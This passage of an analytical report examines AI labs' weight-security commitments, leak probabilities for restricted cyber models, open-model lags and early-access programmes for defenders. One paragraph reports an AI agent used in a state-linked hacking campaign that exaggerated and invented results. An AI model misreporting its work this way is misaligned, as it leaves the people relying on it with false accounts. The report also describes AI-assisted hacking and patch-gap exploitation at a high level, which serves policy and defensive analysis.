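Readers also disagreed about whether people outside Anthropic could be insiders. Claude runs partly on computers owned by large cloud companies, and some of their staff can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. On a broad reading of the policy, those people were insiders because they had authorised access, so theft by them was out of scope. On a narrow reading, only Anthropic's own staff were insiders, so a cloud company that spied on Anthropic would have counted as one of the corporate espionage teams that Anthropic had promised to withstand.

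The wording favours the narrow reading, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and referred to employees again when it explained the change. But this reading committed the company to keeping the weights safe from firms that own the computers they run on, which is very hard. The policy required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment, but did not specify whether the partner's own staff were among the attackers the standard covered. One sentence naming the organisations and job roles that were covered and those that were not would have prevented the dispute.

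### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under its own plans, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer includes the list of attackers or the disputed footnote, so a reader has to look for the list in the Risk Reports.

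Anthropic's recommendations are stricter than its own plans. If a model could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the developer would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. In its own plan for such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends about SL4 for models that could automate the work of top research teams, and says even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Naming contractors settles part of the old argument, but the recommendation still does not mention a cloud provider's staff.

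For models that could automate research, Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" projects, which it had launched by April 2026, to find ways of protecting weights from the best-resourced attackers. Launching a research project is much easier than reaching a security level, but it may be the more honest promise if nobody yet knows how to reach that level.

Anthropic also changed what it does when security falls short. Under the 2025 policy, it would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the required standard. For models capable of automating AI research, it now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors already have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

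None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 concerns hacking, a gap that matters especially for restricted models. In 2025, Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing and mentioned tiered access as a possible response, which is roughly what it later did with Mythos. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking still has no threshold and no chapter of its own, even though it accounts for more of the changes in that report than anything else. Anthropic gives its weights ASL-3 protection, but it originally justified the scope of that protection by citing biological weapons and automated AI research. The policy does not specify what level of security Anthropic considers necessary for a model with Mythos's hacking skills.

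The policy also does not cover what Anthropic would do after a theft. Its 2025 predecessor required the company to promptly identify and fix jailbreaks and other compromises of a deployed system, which would not help with a stolen copy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

AI Lab Watch reviewed OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's commitments while Anthropic's 2025 policy was still in force. OpenAI had a "High" security standard and said it would define a "Critical" one later, but it did not specify which attackers the High standard was meant to stop. AI Lab Watch thought the High standard's themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better.

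OpenAI's defences may have been better than those described in its document. Babel's *FT* relayed a Financial Times report from July 2025 that the company kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet and from other networks. According to the report, it also blocked internet connections that nobody had specifically approved, limited knowledge of new algorithms to the people working on them, and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. A developer aiming for the higher RAND levels would want measures like these. But OpenAI had still not claimed that they would stop any particular attacker, so outsiders had no claim to test.

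Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security levels from SL2 to SL4 for different capabilities, with SL4 for systems that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. This makes it much clearer which attackers the security is meant to stop. However, AI Lab Watch objected that the company gave no details of how it would reach these levels, offered no way to hold it to them, and repeatedly called them recommendations.

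Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was less specific and did not grade attackers by strength. For models in its "high" risk category, Meta said it would limit access to a core research team and protect the models against hacking and exfiltration. For the "critical" category, it said it would stop development and protect the model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

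| Company | Attackers it claims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3, as of August 2026) | Cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using novel attacks | Nothing in version 3.4 |
| OpenAI ("High" standard, as AI Lab Watch reviewed it) | None named | None named | AI Lab Watch mentions no plan |
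| Google DeepMind (as AI Lab Watch reviewed it) | Those matching SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Top-priority state operations; at SL2 and SL3, all major state operations | AI Lab Watch mentions no plan |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers in general | None named | No steps set out |

These texts change quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone comparing frameworks should record the version and date.

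The frameworks AI Lab Watch reviewed also contained a condition about competitors. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it admitted this publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right and promised to press the US government for regulation if it used that right. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them. A claim that rests on these commitments therefore also assumes something about rivals' behaviour, and a careful drafter would add that assumption to the list of conditions.

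### What the evidence supports

The best evidence about Anthropic's security comes from the company itself. Anthropic confirms in an appendix to the August Risk Report, summarised by ai.rud.is, that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own defences and had no obvious reason to understate them. Its judgement about its rivals deserves less weight, because companies keep most of their security measures secret.

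The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats might help an attacker, but without them, outsiders can't tell which controls are complete.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And the incentive to steal the weights grows as developers close other ways of reaching a model's capabilities, such as distillation or accounts with lax identity checks. Each success against distillation or access leaks therefore makes it a little less safe for a planner to assume that the weights will stay contained.

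On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and could not independently verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, used the broader wording "at or below Level 3", which could include a company whose security would stop only amateurs.

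One expert, Brianna Rosen, told the newspaper on the record that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said this was well below what a company would need against a highly capable state such as China. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

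The rating is credible for Anthropic even without the unnamed sources. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and Anthropic admits that its protections do not cover the insiders best placed to steal a model, so "at or just below SL3" is about what one would expect. OpenAI has made no comparable statement in any of these accounts, so the claim about it depends on the two sources and Rosen. OpenAI's reported response is compatible with almost any level on the scale. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the company said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

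A risk claim therefore cannot rely on either company's security to keep weights from a determined state. The claim has to remain true after such a theft, or its author has to state that it does not. This also applies to models that a company never releases. thezvi noted that Anthropic has an internal model, which its August report calls Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He thought its theft would be extremely bad. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but gives thieves more reason to steal it.

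### Should strong security come first?

Some experts want governments to compel developers to improve their security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Gupta reports. AI Lab Watch argues for going well beyond SL3 because, if other developers can immediately steal an AI system that greatly speeds up AI research, the company that built it cannot slow down for safety without losing the race. When it wrote, AI Lab Watch did not think such strong security was necessary yet. But it estimated that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will have started too late.

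Anthropic objects to adopting this condition alone because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It argues that if one company paused to improve its security while others carried on, that company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument against a unilateral promise, but a weaker one against a rule that binds every developer, which is what Neuberger seems to mean by "required". However, an American rule would not bind Chinese developers, so the same argument would apply between countries.

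Companies may also be unable to reach the top of the scale alone. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's announcement of version 3, on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. Anthropic also called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together. This view suits a company with weak defences, but RAND, which had no models to protect, reached much the same view in 2024.

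A company that needs help with SL5 is still responsible for the measures it can take alone. Fixing many of the failures so far, such as a contractor's excessive permissions and an unverified network setting, did not require classified intelligence.

The other objection is that stronger protection could delay new models. Rosen said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. In one of the few figures available, an Anthropic spokesperson told the press that security work had delayed the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, ynet reported. Anthropic was still at about SL3 by the newspaper's account, so reaching SL5 would presumably delay training much more. Whether that is too long depends on what a thief could do with the model. A six-week delay is worth accepting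 to keep a dangerous model from a hostile state, though it is harder to justify if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

A rule for everyone would also need a way to check compliance. AI Lab Watch observes that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so each developer has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners on security. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess their safeguards, according to ProtoThema. This access would help if the evaluators could examine weight security and publish each company's security level without revealing the weaknesses they found.

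AI Lab Watch also proposes that, even before any rule exists, a company could publish the security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and acknowledge when it falls short. Anthropic's policy comes close by listing the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For each dangerous capability, including hacking, a framework for restricted models could list the security level the capability calls for next to the level the developer has reached.

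## Estimating how likely a leak is and what it would cost

A rough estimate of the risk from a leak needs three numbers: how many organisations have access to the model, how likely each one is to leak it in a year, and how long it will be before anyone can download a comparable model. A developer can count the organisations, but any figure for the chance of a leak at each one is close to a guess. Researchers measured the wait for a comparable model several times in 2026, with somewhat different results.

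### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that n organisations have access to a model and each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in a given year. One organisation gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − p. If leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one organisation makes a leak at another no more or less likely, all n get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

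1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 1%, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with the 11 launch partners of Mythos Preview. It would rise to about 87% with the 200 or so organisations that Anthropic had invited a few months later.

The public record is little help in choosing p. If a planner counts the April contractor case as the only leak of Mythos in its first eight months, the rate for the whole programme is 1.5 leaks a year, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 8.4. Because that interval is so wide, the rate's closeness to the 2 leaks a year that 200 partners at 1% each would produce is very weak evidence for 1%. The count also leaves out any leak that nobody noticed or admitted.

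Independence is also a poor assumption, because organisations share vendors. If each partner's 1% risk came entirely from one contractor that all 200 used, the chance of a leak in a year would be 1% instead of 87%, but that leak could expose all 200 accounts. More realistically, a shared contractor adds its own risk. If it has a 5% chance of a breach on top of the partners' 1% each, the total for 11 partners rises from 10% to 15%. Cutting the programme to a single partner would still leave a risk of about 6%, most of it from the contractor.

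Anthropic's contractors were responsible for the April leak, and a count of approved organisations would not have included them. An accurate n also includes the vendors, testing partners and hosting companies that can access the model.

### How much of the head start a leak would cost

The yearly figure is the same whether a leak happens in the first week or the eleventh month. The timing matters a lot to defenders, because a restriction mainly gives them a head start. This head start lasts L years, from the restricted model's first use until a comparable model is freely available. Defenders lose all of it if the model leaks on the first day, and almost none if it leaks on the last.

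If leaks arrive at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance that one has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. Adding up that chance over every day of the head start gives the expected loss:

L − (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

The expected number of leaks a year is −n × ln(1 − p), which is close to n times p when p is small. At a p of 1%, that is about 0.11 leaks a year for 11 partners and 2 for 200. With a head start of four months, or 122 days, the expected loss is about 2 days for 11 partners and 33 days for 200. The table gives results for other values of p and for a head start of seven months.

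| Yearly chance of a leak at each organisation | Organisations | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected days lost from four months | Expected days lost from seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 4 | 12 |
| 1% | 11 | 10% | 2 | 7 |
| 1% | 200 | 87% | 33 | 88 |
| 5% | 11 | 43% | 11 | 31 |
| 5% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 87 | 177 |

The guess about p matters more than anything else in the table. With 200 partners, raising p from 0.1% to 5% increases the expected loss from a few days to most of the head start.

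These averages can also mislead. With 11 partners at 1%, there is a 96% chance of no leak during the four months and a 4% chance of losing about 61 days on average to a leak. The average loss of 2 days matches neither outcome, so a contingency plan has to cope with the loss of two months.

The larger programme may still be the better choice. On these figures, 200 organisations would have 89 days to find and fix flaws before a leak or a public equivalent, while 11 would have about 120. Whether the extra month is worth more than the extra defenders depends on how fast those defenders work.

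The formula leaves out several things, and some of these omissions make it underestimate the losses from leaks. Leaks have tended to come early, which causes greater losses than if they were spread evenly over the period. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and LLaMA was on 4chan within weeks. The formula also covers only the organisations in n, so it excludes theft from the developer itself and escapes during testing. Finally, it keeps L fixed, although a rival with stolen weights or a large set of outputs could release its own equivalent sooner.

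The formula also errs in the other direction, because it counts every leak as the end of the head start. A leak to a few people on Discord who build simple websites does not end it, at least if they share nothing with anyone more dangerous.

### How long the head start lasts

Most estimates of L measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

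"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. They also think their figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. A restricted model is likely to be missing from the index or added late.

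A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a degraded version of the open model.

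A restriction on Mythos is meant to withhold hacking ability, and general ability is only a proxy for that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking directly in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models from January to September 2025.

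AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few and they lack the active defenders a real company would have. It did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. More importantly for Mythos, AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

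How closely the next strong open model, Kimi K3, matched the best closed models depended on the test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment from July. On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the top American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of its ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in a browser engine, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. A planner would therefore count Kimi K3 as a weaker equivalent of the closed models for network intrusion, but would find no open equivalent yet for browser attacks.

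Some outside evidence falls in the same range. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's April article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

GLM-5.3 provides the closest thing to a direct observation of L. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and planned to release it about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The time from 7 April to the planned release at the end of August is just under five months. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Z.ai and argues that GLM-5.3 lacks meaningful safeguards.

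An independent estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index limited to hacking and found in October that GLM-5.3, the top open model, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. That is roughly when Mythos Preview launched if the lag is counted back from October, but about two months before the launch if it is counted back from GLM-5.3's planned release. In the second case, no open model had quite matched Mythos Preview by October.

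A planner could reasonably use a range of four to seven months for hacking and run the calculation at both ends of it. There is no comparable measurement here for biology, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

### Who gains from waiting?

Whether a head start is worth having, as the formulas so far assume, depends on whom the restriction delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this question mathematically and compares policies by welfare, meaning total benefits minus total harms, with later years counting for less.

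The model includes three groups besides the developer. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can seek a substitute for the restricted AI model by stealing it, distilling it or waiting for a foreign release. Defenders also look for substitutes. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. The developer can keep control permanently, give selected defenders the AI model first and release it publicly later, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them immediately with almost no safeguards.

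Commey shows that if sophisticated adversaries and defenders find adequate substitutes for a restricted model at constant rates λS and λD, the restriction gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λS is larger than λD. For example, a restriction mostly delays a hospital's security team if spies can steal or distil a model faster than the team can obtain one legally.

This does not prove that release is better, because opportunistic adversaries have few substitutes and a public release gives them nearly the whole capability. Commey finds that, with other conditions fixed, there can be a rate of adversary substitution above which broad release beats control, but no such rate exists if opportunistic misuse is severe enough or the irreversible losses are large enough.

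Another result bears directly on early access. Suppose that selected defenders finish deploying their protection at rate μ, and the public release comes after time τ. The chance that they finish before both the release and the adversaries is:

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no deadline. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then works only 11% of the time, and an endless one would also work only about 11% of the time.

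In Commey's baseline, which is more favorable to defenders, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries take a little over a year (λS = 0.95). With those values, a four-month window has about a 50% chance of success and a seven-month window about 63%.

Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, but they are easy to add. If a leak gives the adversaries what they need, the leak rate adds to λS. With a leak rate of 1% per partner, 11 partners lower the 50% to 49%, and 200 partners lower it to 38%. These estimates are too pessimistic if most leaks never reach a sophisticated adversary. They also leave out the main benefit of more partners, which is that they protect more systems.

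Commey finds that early access for defenders is the best of the four policies at the baseline, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control is clearly worse, and release with minimal safeguards is worst. But the best early-access window is 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards is best in 43.6% of cases, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%.

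Those percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Permanent control's share rises from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from data.

Another weakness of the model is that its baseline penalises open release for being irreversible but doesn't penalise permanent control for breaches of the developer's systems. When Commey raises the breach penalty from the bottom to the top of its range, permanent control's share of wins falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. Anyone who cites the model in favour of tight control therefore has to account for the harm if control fails.

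Commey's model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. In 2026 a likely substitute for either was a new open-weight model, which becomes available to both on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the assumption rules out such shared events. Commey's model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, which fits badly with Kimi K3's mixed results.

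The model is still useful as a list of what to measure. Any claim in a framework that restriction has a benefit should come with estimates of how soon each group could get a substitute and how quickly defenders will act, not only the length of the window.

### What changes the harm

Two leaks of the same model on the same day can do very different amounts of damage.

The computing power needed to run a stolen model limits who can use it. An intruder with a login uses the developer's machines, but a thief with the weights must obtain hardware, sometimes a lot of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running the model would take more memory still. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

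This barrier keeps out individuals more than states or well-funded criminals, and it does not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Once someone hosts a model, using it can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with $85 for the two Claude models.

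The attacker's skill also matters. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used a commercial AI agent in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded. It also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check them. Amateurs with the same tool might not have noticed the errors.

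In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models to change criminal hacking more broadly. Criminals could manage teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in instead of relying on different specialists and suppliers, as they do today. Privacy would be a large part of the change, since Anthropic could detect and study the 2025 campaign only because the attackers were using its service.

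Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems nobody had updated. In their view, AI lets attackers exploit such gaps at a larger scale but does not yet get them into well-maintained systems. They were judging past campaigns. A leaked Mythos would be a harder test for well-maintained systems, because it can find flaws that even a careful organisation does not know it has.

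Whether the leak is secret or public also matters. A secret leak arms only one attacker, but defenders don't know they need to hurry, and the thief can save the best flaws for important targets. A public leak arms many more people at once, including opportunistic adversaries who could not have stolen the model, but it also warns everyone. In Commey's terms, publishing a stolen model with its refusals removed is close to release with minimal safeguards, which is the worst policy at the baseline, except that nobody has prepared for the leak.

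The expected-days formula cannot distinguish between these cases, so a planner should estimate them separately and not assume that the secret leak is milder because fewer people have the model.

Finally, some damage is repairable. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. Even a few weeks' warning can therefore remove some of the harm permanently. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, each needing a single click from the victim, for about $1,000 apiece.

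Organisations that adapt slowly stay exposed the longest. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a critic's point that a hospital can't change its practices in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Repairs also cannot recover stolen data or undo disruption to operations.

For biology, the expected number of days lost is a poor measure of harm, because no software update protects people from a pathogen. If a leaked model helps someone make and release one, closing the account afterwards won't undo the release, and vaccines and treatments take time even when they are possible. An assessor has to estimate the chance that a leak reaches someone who wants to cause such harm and could carry out the laboratory work, and then weigh a very small probability against a very large number of deaths. The assessor can't get that weighting from Commey's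 model either, because the value of preventing a catastrophe is one of its inputs.

### Does a leak matter if equivalents are coming anyway?

Some commentators think that progress in open-weight models makes the effort rather pointless. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking tools from attackers. Applied to leaks, the argument is that an equivalent model will be freely available within months, so a leak only brings the harm forward a little. A state that already has an equivalent would gain nothing from the leak.

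The argument is sound for some leaks. A leak three months into a four-month head start shortens it by one month. Commey's model also supports the point about states: if an adversary already has an adequate substitute, the restriction doesn't change its capability and may only deprive defenders.

This argument fails for early leaks, which are the kind that have happened so far. Nothing comparable to Mythos Preview was available to download on 7 April. Developers also keep replacing their restricted models. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had moved on from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, so a leak of its current model would have exposed something newer than the open equivalent. As long as developers keep improving their models faster than open ones catch up, a leak of the latest model will expose capabilities that open models lack.

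People also tend to announce equivalents too soon. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably still the best open-weight model for hacking at the time.

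The argument is also somewhat circular. Equivalent models may arrive quickly partly because competitors distil the leading ones, as US officials have alleged of Kimi K3. A developer that relaxed its controls because it expected equivalents soon could make them arrive sooner.

Events in autumn 2026 partly test how much a few months matter. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained the people who respond to them. He thinks more people and resources are going into fixing the internet, and that the strain looks like the system working. This is compatible with a useful head start, since every flaw that defenders fixed before October left one fewer to handle that month. But disclosures rise whether defenders or attackers are finding more flaws, and it is unclear from the episode how much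 of the rush came from open models.

The argument has hardly any support yet for biology, because it depends on a measured lag and the measurements above cover only general ability and hacking. Developers of open models can also leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, so an open equivalent might take much longer to appear, or never appear. Even if one were six months away, a leak would add six months in which someone could cause irreparable harm.

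An assessor who argues that an equivalent model already exists should have to name that model, the date on which anyone could download it, and the test on which the two models scored alike. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, which nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, against 78% for Mythos 5. On those figures, an assessor could fairly have claimed that an equivalent existed for finding flaws, but not for exploiting them.

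## Choosing who gets early access and using the head start

A head start of four to seven months protects people only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. A framework for a restricted model therefore has to specify who gets early access and what they should have fixed by the time everyone else catches up.

### Buying time

The idea predates the restricted models of 2026. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread gets harder as more developers appear, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They wanted society to adapt as well, by which they meant reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

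In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner called the gap between the best models and the widely available ones the "adaptation buffer". Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so anyone trying to contain that ability permanently would have to monitor more and more people with less and less success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related comparison with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

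Toner valued the delay because it gives society a limited period in which it knows what attackers will soon be able to do, and she did not conclude that developers should release everything. Developers can lengthen that period by temporarily holding a model back. They can also forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that defenders start work before the model exists.

Toner doubted that this would be enough if AI advanced very fast or several threats arrived together. Her list for cybersecurity includes a massive effort to educate the operators of critical infrastructure, which would barely have begun after four months. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She was much less hopeful about adapting to AI models that act against human wishes, so her argument offers little to someone planning for models that escape.

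### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use such a buffer. The 11 launch partners were three cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

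The programme grew to roughly 200 organisations in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the 150 or so newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

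Each added partner can repair more software but is also another place from which the model could leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, as in the earlier illustration, adding one partner to a small programme shortens everyone's four-month head start by about five hours on average. The newcomer is worth adding if it would do more good in four months than all the other partners would do in those five hours. A company whose code serves 100 million people easily meets that test, but one that only wants to check its own office network may not, especially if it relies on contractors who make a leak more likely.

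Some defenders can benefit without access to the model. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent the findings to the projects' maintainers.

### Terms of access

Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A hand-picked list cannot grow that large. In October Anthropic replaced its list with the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

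| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

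All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a verified identity can now use one. Anthropic controls the danger mainly by deciding how far to relax the safeguards in each tier. The cap of 25 users per approval also limits access. If each of the 200 Glasswing members holds one approval, at most 5,000 people can use the least guarded version.

Organisations in the lowest tier must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace their API keys every seven days. The higher tiers add background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Applicants themselves attest that they have these measures in place, though Anthropic's console enforces some of them. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access.

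These rules apply to customers. If Anthropic had also imposed the seven-day limit on its vendors, the April leak might have been shorter, unless the contractors could get another key through the same flaw.

A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude on a customer's behalf. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and review its work, and the customer receives only the finished result. This protects more organisations without giving each one an account that could be compromised.

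OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), and it has since put limits on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI seems to have started by verifying people who applied, whereas Anthropic started by picking organisations whose software mattered most. Verification can serve many more defenders, but the developer learns less about how many people each one protects. It can also be quick, though an impostor with convincing documents could be approved just as quickly. AppSec Santa's writer describes Anthropic's safeguards blocking a piece of work in the morning and the company approving the same person that afternoon.

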